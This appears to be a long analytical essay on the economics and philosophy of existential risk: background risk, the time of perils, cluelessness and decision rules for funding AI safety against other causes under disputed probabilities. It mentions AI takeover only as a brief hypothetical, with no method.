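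Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent in every century. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On their highest estimate of the danger, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the correction to this estimate by adding a total risk of 20 per cent a century, which raises the cost to $50. If the money lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

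By the same method, if $250 billion removed 1 per cent of this century's AI risk, saving a year of life would cost about $42 on Ord's figures and $66 on the superforecasters'. The two costs are close, even though Ord's AI risk is 26 times the superforecasters', because the model depends only on AI's share of the total risk, which is 60 per cent for Ord and 38 per cent for the superforecasters. If $1 billion would be enough, as Kosonen guesses, both costs fall below 30 cents. Uncertainty about what the money would achieve therefore matters more than the background risk does.

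Thorstad's constant value for each century may be too stingy, since later centuries could have more people or better lives. He works out the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk if value instead grows in proportion to time, or to its square:

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
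| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth in the value of later centuries strengthens the optimist's case far more than the pessimist's, because pessimists don't expect humanity to survive to the best centuries. Even lasting reductions in risk add little value on the pessimist's view. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in this century and every later one would be worth five-ninths of a century.

### A dangerous period that ends

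The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the ability to destroy themselves and before they learn how to avoid doing so. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it makes a long and fairly safe future possible.

Thorstad accepts that this could restore very large stakes, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. He gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in this century:

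| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving Saturday. If it lasts all year, the person is almost certain to die whatever happens on Saturday, and might do better to enjoy the day than to spend much on surviving it.

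The ordinary idea that bigger risks deserve more effort also partly holds again if the dangerous period is short. The value of a 10 per cent cut in risk peaks when the risk is about 50 per cent a century if the period lasts two centuries, but at about 10 per cent a century if it lasts ten.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, and by that reasoning more powerful technology should raise it further. Lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would take a 2,000-fold reduction. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts lack detail. He considers greater unity, for example, and points out that India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have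 less than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that risk will fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of the danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. He adds that safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on protection that benefits the whole world. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a small colony on Mars too.

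Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, getting through the arrival of AI safely would be worth far more than one century. A single authority that nobody could remove might become a permanent tyranny, but AI might also make the world safer in less drastic ways, and Thorstad's arguments about wisdom, wealth and space don't rule that out.

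The time of perils can also affect the calculation for someone who thinks it unlikely. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent a century should value cutting this century's risk by a tenth at about 16 centuries, even if the other 90 per cent adds almost nothing. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point against Thorstad about constant risks. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as for a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

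These replies show that the simple model is a poor guide for anyone who is unsure of it, but they also make the answer depend heavily on small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. If the person's 10 per cent chance were 0.1 per cent, the 16 centuries would fall to about 25 years.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Most of the dangers on any list would leave people alive, and background risk works differently for such dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models a society whose consumption grows steadily except when random disasters strike, each of which permanently reduces consumption. Society can prevent any type of disaster by paying a permanent tax. The benefit of prevention is the largest share of consumption that people would give up for it.

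Their simplest example has just two dates, now and later. Consumption is 1 today. Two disasters are certain to happen later, and each will halve whatever consumption there is, so doing nothing leaves a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption at both dates. People care more about a loss when they are poor, which the example represents by scoring each date as −1 divided by consumption:

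| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40 per cent of their consumption to prevent either of two disasters while the other still threatened them. Preventing each one costs 35 per cent, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to prevent only one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35 per cent would then hurt them more than the second project would help.

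The example also shows that background risk can raise the value of prevention. If there were only one disaster, people would pay no more than 33 per cent to avoid it, and the project would fail the test. The second disaster makes them willing to pay 40 per cent, because they expect to be poorer later and to need the money more. Martin and Pindyck find that this happens whenever people are sufficiently risk-averse, and economists usually assume they are. With extinction, background risk lowers the value of prevention, as in p(1 − q), because a second catastrophe would leave nobody to benefit from having avoided the first.

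Choosing the worst disaster first and then moving down the list can also give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, preventing the first of three disasters costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while preventing each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society can prevent only one, the first is the best choice. Preventing all three is better, but the best option is to prevent the second and third and accept the first.

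Many small projects cause the same trouble as a few large ones. Suppose society faces a long list of identical disasters, and preventing each is worth 2 per cent of consumption but costs 1.5 per cent. If society dislikes loss as much as in the two-date example, it should prevent only 17 of them. A government that acted on every danger worth preventing on its own, as someone with Noah Smith's list might demand, would impoverish the people it was protecting.

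Martin and Pindyck's result matters for AI mainly when the measures are very expensive. A few billion dollars for safety research is a tiny share of world consumption, so it hardly affects what people can spend on vaccines. Giving up advanced AI for a century might mean losing an enormous amount of growth, and Martin and Pindyck would want to weigh that loss together with everything else society was giving up.

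Their list of seven real catastrophes includes a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change, but not AI, and they describe their numbers as rough. Each of the seven would be worth preventing if considered alone. With a moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With a stronger aversion, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Extinction doesn't fit their model well. As consumption approaches zero, a score of −1 divided by consumption falls without limit, so the model implies that people would pay almost everything they had to remove even the slightest chance of extinction.

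### When AI changes the other dangers

All these calculations begin by treating AI and the other dangers as independent. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held meetings for 18 months on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the work. Summing up the result in the federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett writes that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks.

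*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI could increase all three by giving attackers new abilities, adding opaque systems that can fail, and leaving people less time to respond. If it raised each by half, the risk would more than triple. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the three quantities. AI can also lower them, because a system that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for a defender.

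With nuclear weapons, the worry is mostly about how AI affects human decisions. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that military AI could make countries less confident in their ability to retaliate, expose command systems to hackers, and cause more false alarms. A government that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to fire first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine make the launch decision, but that AI makes war more likely through arms races and miscalculation. In biology, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts expected AI to match top teams of virologists at troubleshooting only after 2030, but tests showed that it already had. Troubleshooting is only one part of making a weapon, and the same skill also helps vaccine developers.

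Such links can change the value of prevention by more than background risk does. Let p now stand for loss of control alone, with p and q both at 10 per cent. If the two are independent, removing p raises the chance of survival from 81 to 90 per cent, a gain of 9 points. Three other cases give different answers:

- The dangers share a cause, such as a war between great powers, and half the worlds that lose control of AI would have been destroyed anyway. The gain is 5 points.
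- Military AI accounts for 2 points of the background risk, and the same safety measures remove those too. Survival rises to 92 per cent, a gain of 11 points.
- AI has been holding the background risk down, through better vaccines for instance, and people remove p by banning AI. The background risk returns to 15 per cent, and the gain is only 4 points.

The value of preventing an AI catastrophe therefore depends on how people prevent it. Making AI safe keeps whatever protection it offers against other dangers, which people would lose by going without AI.

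Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include this trade-off in a formal model of economic growth and extinction. They consider only loss of control, and ask how much a planner acting for all humanity would pay to avoid it. The planner would pay a great deal even when the risk is low, and may refuse to develop AI that can do every job if some risk of extinction remains. The result reverses only if there is no limit to how good life can get, so that enough growth could make up for the risk of extinction. They also allow for a background hazard of extinction, which AI could lower through vaccines and disarmament or raise through new pathogens and nuclear escalation.

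By a rough calculation from the superforecasters' figures, AI would have to remove about three-fifths of all other extinction risk this century to justify its own risk on grounds of survival alone. On Ord's figures, even removing all the other risk wouldn't be enough, because it is about 7 per cent and the risk from AI is 10 per cent.

Over a longer period the answer can change, since the other dangers recur every century and the transition to advanced AI might happen only once. At a risk of 7.4 per cent a century, humanity without AI has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving two centuries. If AI carried a one-time 10 per cent risk and then removed every other danger, the chance would be 90 per cent. Waiting a century before building it would be better only if the delay brought the risk from AI below about 3 per cent.

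## If nobody can foresee the long run, is there still reason to act on AI risk?

Comparing building advanced AI now with waiting a century requires guessing how humanity will fare over two hundred years. Cowen thinks such guesses are worthless, whether they come from optimists or pessimists. If he is right, arguments about the long-run harm from a catastrophe should not count.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no adequate ground for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. It can arise for very small actions as well as for revolutionary technologies.

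### A few seconds' delay

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarize his argument. Many acts, both important and trivial, help determine which people come to exist. The effects then spread in ways nobody can trace, so the consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean".

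The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes the timing of both your journeys, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and that delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of your having stopped.

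G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an action's effects fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on your choice probably grows with each generation.

The good and bad effects will only partly cancel out, and what is left over tends to grow. Suppose each effect is equally likely to be worth plus one or minus one. The total is on average about 8 away from zero after 100 effects, about 80 after 10,000, and about 800 after a million. If helping the old lady is worth one, that is soon small compared with the total of the other effects, so nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

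Greaves still thinks you should help the old lady, because a sensible choice depends on expected value, not on how things happen to turn out. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past might do so too, through an exactly parallel chain of chance meetings. Nothing favours either story, so they are equally likely and cancel out, and the choice depends only on the foreseeable benefit to her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't consider it a real problem.

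Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers about coloured books and lists of possible futures. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false. But she thinks some restricted version must be true because medical statistics depend on similar reasoning, although nobody yet knows how to state it. The stories about the dictator also avoid the problem with lists, because anyone who splits one story into ten versions can split its mirror image into ten as well, which keeps the two sides equal.

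### A grant that might backfire

Suppose a foundation officer is deciding whether to give $1 million to a laboratory that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. The grant might bring a researcher to a new city, where she has a child who grows up to build a dangerous machine. Rejecting the application might lead to the birth of an equally dangerous child somewhere else. This is simple cluelessness, and the officer can ignore both possibilities.

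The chance that the research itself will backfire is harder to ignore. A company that can control its systems better can sell them for more purposes, which may help it build more powerful ones sooner. It may also take bigger risks because it trusts its new safeguards. Rejecting the application has no matching tendency to speed up AI, so these possibilities don't come in mirror-image pairs.

Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. We have specific reasons to think that the less foreseeable effects of one choice would be much better, specific reasons to think the same of the other choice, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing mosquito nets, which saves children's lives but also affects population size. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.

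Some made-up figures show the difficulty. Suppose the grant will either make AI safer overall, saving 300 lives in expectation, or speed up dangerous development, costing 200. If p is the probability that it makes AI safer, the expected number of lives saved is:

300p − 200(1 − p) = 500p − 200

The grant does good on balance if p is above 40 per cent. If the officer can defend 70 per cent, the grant saves 150 lives in expectation. But if she can say only that p is between 20 and 80 per cent, the expected result could be anything from 100 lives lost to 200 saved.

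Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the probabilities cover a range like this:

- **Liberal:** the officer may choose an option unless some alternative is better across the whole range. She may fund the laboratory or refuse.
- **Restrictive:** she may choose an option only if no alternative is better anywhere in the range. Both funding and refusing are then wrong.
- **Indeterminate:** when the probabilities in the range disagree, there is no definite fact about whether she may fund it.

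Greaves tentatively thinks the indeterminate rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She also takes seriously the reply that the officer should settle on a probability and act on it. People already face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to have children or give up caffeine, and governments face it when they decide whether to go to war. Most people accept that they have to use their judgment, and the officer can do the same. But unlike someone who gives up caffeine, the officer may not learn fairly soon whether the choice was a mistake.

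In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) draws a bleaker conclusion from the liberal rule. He argues that no compelling theory of choice can count long-run effects, reflect how deep our uncertainty is, and still support the usual priorities of effective altruists. On this view, the officer could fund the laboratory without doing anything wrong, but she couldn't say that a colleague who preferred another cause was making a mistake.

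### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The officer at least knows which two results to worry about. Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people who want to improve the whole future face a further problem, which he calls unawareness, because nobody has thought of many of the possible results of their actions. Someone assessing the car in 1900 might have listed faster travel and road deaths, but probably not out-of-town shopping centres.

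An analyst can add a line to the list for "everything we haven't thought of", but *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no principled way to decide what probability to give it. The paper concludes that people should use very wide ranges of probability when they judge the distant future. The officer has specific reasons to expect surprises in both directions and no reason to think that they balance exactly, so she can't assume that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel, as they did for the old lady.

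The argument is still in dispute. Effective altruists discussed replies to DiGiovanni in August during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). On his standard, preferring one action to another requires grounds to expect that an ideal evaluator, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. One reply, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, argues that we might learn the evaluator's verdict indirectly. For example, a patient can have good reason to think that a full set of tests would favour an operation, even if no one has done the tests. That seems right in principle, but the patient can rely on doctors who have seen thousands of similar cases, and we have no comparable experience with transitions to advanced AI.

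### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", a way to choose despite cluelessness. We set aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better, and decide based on the rest.

Mogensen gives the example of a donor choosing between mosquito nets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units of value to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if she buys nets, because the nets may lead to a larger population.

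The wish has a total expected value of 6, and the nets have one between −60 and 15, so a donor who counts everyone can't rank them. But she isn't clueless about the effects on the two children, and for them the nets do ten times as much good as the wish. Under bracketing, she sets future generations aside and buys the nets.

Bracketing person by person can lead us to choose the worse option. Suppose one option will give 20 units of benefit to either Ann or Bob, but nobody knows which. Another will give 10 to whichever of them would have missed out, and 1 to Carol. We can't tell which option is better for Ann or for Bob, so we set them both aside and choose the second option for Carol's sake, although the first does more good whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups whose total benefit we can judge. This matters for AI because a safety measure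 could clearly help humanity even if nobody could say which people it would save.

Their preferred version still has the awkward feature that it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They answer that people who plan their choices as a sequence can avoid being led around this circle and ending up with less than they started with.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours work with clear near-term benefits over attempts to shape the far future. AI safety work could count as either. Suppose all the lives in the foundation officer's calculation belong to people alive today. As long as p could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, she is clueless about the grant's effect on them too, and bracketing gives her no reason to make it. If she could narrow p to between 50 and 80 per cent, the grant would save between 50 and 200 of them in expectation. She could then fund it for their sake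 and set aside its effects on future generations.

### Cowen's argument that there is no standing still

Cowen argues that uncertainty is no reason to stop developing AI. He imagines a critic asking whether anyone would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely. He replies that the calm of recent decades will end whatever anyone does about AI, so there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He thinks people should therefore ask whether they will get anything in return for the upheaval.

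This is a good answer to someone who thinks that halting AI would keep the world as it is, but it doesn't show that going ahead is better. If a fire breaks out in the airport terminal, the passenger can no longer assume that staying is safe, but whether she should board depends on how dangerous the fire and the plane are. If staying carries a 2 per cent chance of death and flying a 10 per cent chance, she should stay and look for an exit. She might also ask someone to check the engines. Cowen supports the equivalent for AI, which is alignment research, and nothing in his argument about stasis counts against spending more on it.

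So the argument removes one reason for holding back, but Cowen needs further claims to conclude that "we should take the plunge". He says that AI can bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. He adds that waiting might leave the world with a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation when countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

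Cowen may be right about all of this, but these are forecasts about a radical new technology. If nobody can foresee such futures, he can't either. Under the liberal rule, a clueless government is equally permitted to go ahead with the technology or hold back. This objection uses only Cowen's own premise, so it requires no moral view about future people.

Cowen could appeal to history, since he thinks anyone replaying the past would choose to have the printing press again. This argument works without foresight, but only if AI resembles the printing press. He could also say that some consequences are large enough to judge despite the uncertainty. Greaves notes that in a 2006 paper Cowen thought that unforeseen effects cancelling out was a good enough answer to cluelessness, at least for "big" actions. She disagrees, but if he is right, his answer should cover preventing human extinction, which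 must be among the biggest actions there are.

### Near effects and far effects

In his 2023 essay, Cowen concedes that people can predict the short-term effects of radical technologies, "albeit imperfectly". People who worry about AI risk can use this point too. In 1945 nobody could have foreseen how nuclear weapons would shape the politics of 2026, but physicists had a good idea of what one bomb would do to a city. If very powerful AI arrives within years, whether people can control it is partly a question about the near future.

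Even the next few years are hard to predict. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated what AI would do in mathematics only three years later. The foundation officer's uncertainty about whether her grant would speed up dangerous development also concerns the next few years, but she can act on it because she can get feedback, which she couldn't get about effects in the twenty-third century. She can ask what the laboratory plans to publish, see within a year or two whether companies are using its methods to make their systems safer or just to release them faster, and stop paying if the answer is bad.

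A 1 per cent chance that everyone will die within twenty years is an expected loss of 83 million of the people alive today. Someone who cares nothing for later generations can still want to reduce that risk, if she has some idea of what would help.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

People who do care about the far future can also reply that some events, most clearly human extinction, would settle what happens for a very long time. We know that extinction would leave no people at all, whereas we can't say whether a tax reform will do good or harm over a thousand years. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, whom Kollin and colleagues quote, doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities would put the benefit of work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. At that rate the officer's $1 million would save ten lives, whereas the low end of her range was a loss of 100.

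Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident. Even if extinction is certainly bad, it may be unclear which actions make it less likely. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich's examples of how prevention can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, research on new germs might help someone build a weapon, and publicity about possible catastrophes might give ideas to people who want to cause them. For AI, this criticism is stronger against a research programme that people hope will help than against a measure whose effects they can check as they go.

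Extinction also differs from most mistakes because nobody survives to correct it. A country that delays AI too long can change its mind, although it can't bring back those who died waiting for a cure. A permanent tyranny might be impossible to correct too, so the danger of irreversible mistakes is a reason to keep options open, not to accept every measure that might prevent extinction.

How much weight the irreversibility of extinction deserves depends on one's view about future people. For people alive today, death is irreversible whether one person dies or everyone does. Extinction also prevents all later generations from living and from repairing our mistakes, but this matters only to someone who cares whether those generations exist.

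As a rough calculation, suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save 8.3 million of the people alive today in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. If AI would have prevented just 1.4 per cent of those deaths, the delay would lead to as many deaths as it prevented.

Counting future generations makes the same cut in risk worth about fifteen times as much, on Thorstad's simple model and Ord's figures. On that count, if each death that AI prevented gave someone another 40 years, AI would have to prevent about a fifth of all deaths during the decade to make up for the added risk.

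## How should money and effort be divided when the odds cannot be agreed?

A government deciding whether to delay AI, or a foundation deciding whom to fund, can't wait for forecasters to agree about the danger. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing when the odds are disputed, and one hypothetical choice is enough to compare them.

A funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. The asteroid project would halve the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which everyone puts at one in a million. The AI project would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth, so a risk of 10 per cent would fall to 9.9 per cent. People disagree about how large the AI risk is. The table gives the expected number of lives saved among the 8.3 billion people now alive.

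| AI risk | Asteroid project | AI project | Which prevents more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,150 | 83 | Asteroid project, 50 times |
| 0.4% | 4,150 | 332,000 | AI project, 80 times |
| 10% | 4,150 | 8.3 million | AI project, 2,000 times |

The two projects prevent the same amount of risk if the AI risk is one in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the AI experts' 3 per cent are both far above that, so both estimates favour the AI project despite differing eightfold. At Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 per cent, the asteroid project prevents ten times as much risk as the AI project.

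The AI project's backers promised to cut the risk by 1 per cent of its size, but that figure is also a guess. If the AI risk is 0.4 per cent, the asteroid project is the better choice only if the AI project cuts the risk by less than 0.0125 per cent of its size, an eightieth of what its backers promised. If the risk is 10 per cent, the asteroid project is better only if the AI project achieves less than a two-thousandth of the promised cut.

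### Averaging the estimates

The most familiar rule is to give each estimate a weight, average them and choose the project with the higher expected value. If the three estimates get equal weight, the AI risk averages about 3.5 per cent, and the AI project prevents nearly 700 times as much risk as the asteroid project.

The weights matter only if they are very lopsided. A sceptic might be 99.9 per cent sure that the AI risk is one in a million, but allow a 0.1 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. She should still expect the AI project to save about twice as many lives as the other. The expected numbers are equal only when she is about 99.95 per cent sure of the one-in-a-million figure.

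Some people will see that result as a good argument for AI safety, and others as a good argument against averaging. Nearly all the expected benefit comes from the 0.1 per cent, and the sceptic probably has no evidence for choosing that figure over 0.01 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the asteroid project would be the better choice. People who disagree about the risk will usually disagree about the weights as well, so averaging works better for a donor who only has to satisfy herself than for a government, which has to satisfy people who would choose different weights.

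### Planning for the worst

A cautious funder might ignore the weights and prepare for the worst case. If she compares only the worst possible outcomes, she can't choose between the projects on that basis, because humanity could still die out after either one.

A more useful rule is to judge each option by its lowest estimated value. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather. One forecast gives the trip an expected value of 4.7, and another gives it 3.3. A person with the strongest possible aversion to unknown odds values the trip at 3.3.

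The worst case the funder considers is a 10 per cent risk from AI. In that case, the asteroid project would leave a total risk of about 10.00005 per cent and the AI project about 9.9001 per cent, so she chooses the AI project.

Under this rule, the most alarming estimate determines the decision. If staying at home is worth 3.5, a person who follows the rule never goes to the beach, even if the gloomy forecast comes from the least reliable forecaster. If the funder adds Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 per cent to her list, she has to plan as though it were true.

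### Limiting regret

Minimax regret also depends on extremes, but it compares each option's result with the best result the funder could have had. The course slides *Robust decision-making* (2025) describe regret as the loss from choosing "incorrectly". The funder works out the largest regret each option could bring, then picks the option with the smallest one.

If the AI risk is one in a million, she saves about 4,070 fewer people than she could have by choosing the AI project. If the risk is 10 per cent, she saves nearly 8.3 million fewer by choosing the asteroid project. She therefore chooses the AI project. If she can divide the money, and half the money does half the good, then under the rule she gives the asteroid project about $49,000 of every $100 million.

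An odd flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose one vaccine programme would save 8 people in a mild outbreak and 2 in a severe one, while a second would save 3 and 6. The first programme's largest regret is 4 and the second's is 5, so a health minister using this rule picks the first. Then someone proposes a third programme that would save nobody in a mild outbreak and 10 in a severe one. The largest regrets become 8, 5 and 8, so the minister should now switch to the second programme, although neither of the original two has changed.

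### Disliking unknown odds

Many people would rather bet on odds they know. In the example, the asteroid project is expected to save 4,150 people on every estimate, while the AI project is expected to save only 83 on the lowest estimate. A funder who judges each project by its lowest estimate chooses the asteroid project.

But the AI project loses only if the funder's dislike of unknown odds is extreme. Buchak discusses a family of rules that combine the lowest and highest expected values. Under such a rule, if the funder gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to the lowest value and 0.1 per cent to the highest, the AI project scores about 8,400 and ranks first again.

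Both rules depend on the worst estimate, but they led to different projects because the funders judged "worst" differently. The funder who planned for the worst considered how dangerous the world would be and chose the AI project, while the one who disliked unknown odds considered how much good she would do herself and chose the asteroid project. An AI risk of 10 per cent is the worst estimate for the world, but it is also the one at which the AI project does the most good.

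*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that a benevolent person cares about the world. In its example, Jacinta and Abdullah pass a pond where a child is drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta wants to do the good herself, so she jumps in first, at the child's expense.

Greaves and colleagues show that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make can reject an option that gives the world as a whole better prospects. Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit the east or west side of a valley, and there is only one rescue boat. If the boat stays where it is, ten people will survive a flood in the east and nobody will survive one in the west. If a volunteer moves it, nobody will survive a flood in the east and 11 people will survive one in the west. Moving the boat is better, because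 it replaces an even chance of ten survivors with an even chance of 11. But the volunteer may see moving it as a gamble between saving 11 people and causing ten deaths, and leave it where it is.

*Better difference-making views* defends modified versions of this attitude. One is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so the volunteer would compare zero survivors with zero, and 11 with ten, and move the boat. Another is to stop treating inaction as the default. Greaves and colleagues accept that wanting to make a difference can be reasonable, since a person may want a meaningful life. They deny only that such preferences are purely benevolent.

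Buchak also argues that aversion to unknown odds can be a good reason to divide a donation. One research programme might save 100 people if controlling AI is hard, and another might save 100 if it is easy. If the chance that it is hard could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, funding either programme alone might save only 20 people in expectation, while splitting the money equally saves 50 in expectation whatever the chance is. Dividing money between the AI and asteroid projects offers no such protection, since the asteroid project already does the same amount of good on every estimate.

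### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan instead of probabilities. Analysts test the plan against a wide range of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it and test it again. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when the future is deeply uncertain.

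In the example, the AI project does less good than the asteroid project if the AI risk is below one in 20,000, or if the project achieves much less than its backers expect. The funder can therefore focus on investigating those two possibilities. She doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 0.4 or 10 per cent, because she would choose the same project either way. She might also redesign the AI project so that it does some good even if the risk is tiny, for instance by requiring the researchers to publish tools that make ordinary software more secure.

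A robust policy does acceptably well across the whole range of disputed probabilities, so the choice of project depends on what counts as acceptable. If a project must save at least 1,000 people on every estimate, only the asteroid project qualifies. If it must always save at least 1 per cent as many people as the better project would, only the AI project qualifies. In their worst cases, the AI project saves 2 per cent as many and the asteroid project saves 0.05 per cent. Analysts can still disagree about which standard to use after running thousands of simulations.

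### Splitting the money among worldviews

Large foundations often divide their money among several causes instead of putting it all into one. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defends this practice at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the world's poorest people, preventing global catastrophes or helping farm animals.

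Karnofsky begins with the case against splitting money between causes. A malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against battery cages could provide the equivalent of a year of life for a hen for about a cent. Someone who values hens and people equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and someone who thinks hens don't suffer should think they do none. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were equally good. A funder who wants to do the most good could therefore give everything to the option that is more likely to do good, or that could do more of it, and accept the chance of achieving nothing.

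Karnofsky's case for spreading money across causes depends on the funder finding several worldviews highly plausible, and on extra money for any one cause doing less and less good. He roughly guesses that ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and a tenth of the budget does five units of good in the best one and one unit in each of the others. At that rate, spending everything on the best cause achieves ten units, while spreading the money evenly achieves 14, five from the best cause and nine from the rest.

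The same guess implies that half a budget does about 81 per cent as much good as the whole. If the funder splits her money equally between asteroids and AI, people who put the AI risk at 10 per cent and people who put it at one in a million both lose less than a fifth of the good they hoped for. If all the money went to AI, the one-in-a-million group would lose 98 per cent, and if it all went to asteroids, the 10 per cent group would lose more than 99.9 per cent.

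Karnofsky describes a bargain that people with different values might make before they know which of them will control most of the money. They would agree that whoever ends up with it will spend some on each person's favourite cause. The one who gets the money would give up some of what she wanted, but the others would gain a great deal.

The case for splitting weakens when a funder is confident that one cause is far better. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns, and if AI risk is 10 per cent, the difference here is 2,000-fold. He also doesn't recommend splitting to someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, because sums that small don't run into diminishing returns.

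Someone also has to decide which worldviews deserve a share. If shares are equal, counting "AI misuse" and "loss of control" separately doubles what AI gets. This is the same mistake as treating a possible future as more likely after splitting it into parts. Karnofsky doesn't say the shares should be equal, and in 2016 his foundation had no detailed method for setting them. It mostly funded each cause until the returns fell sharply or looked worse than returns elsewhere.

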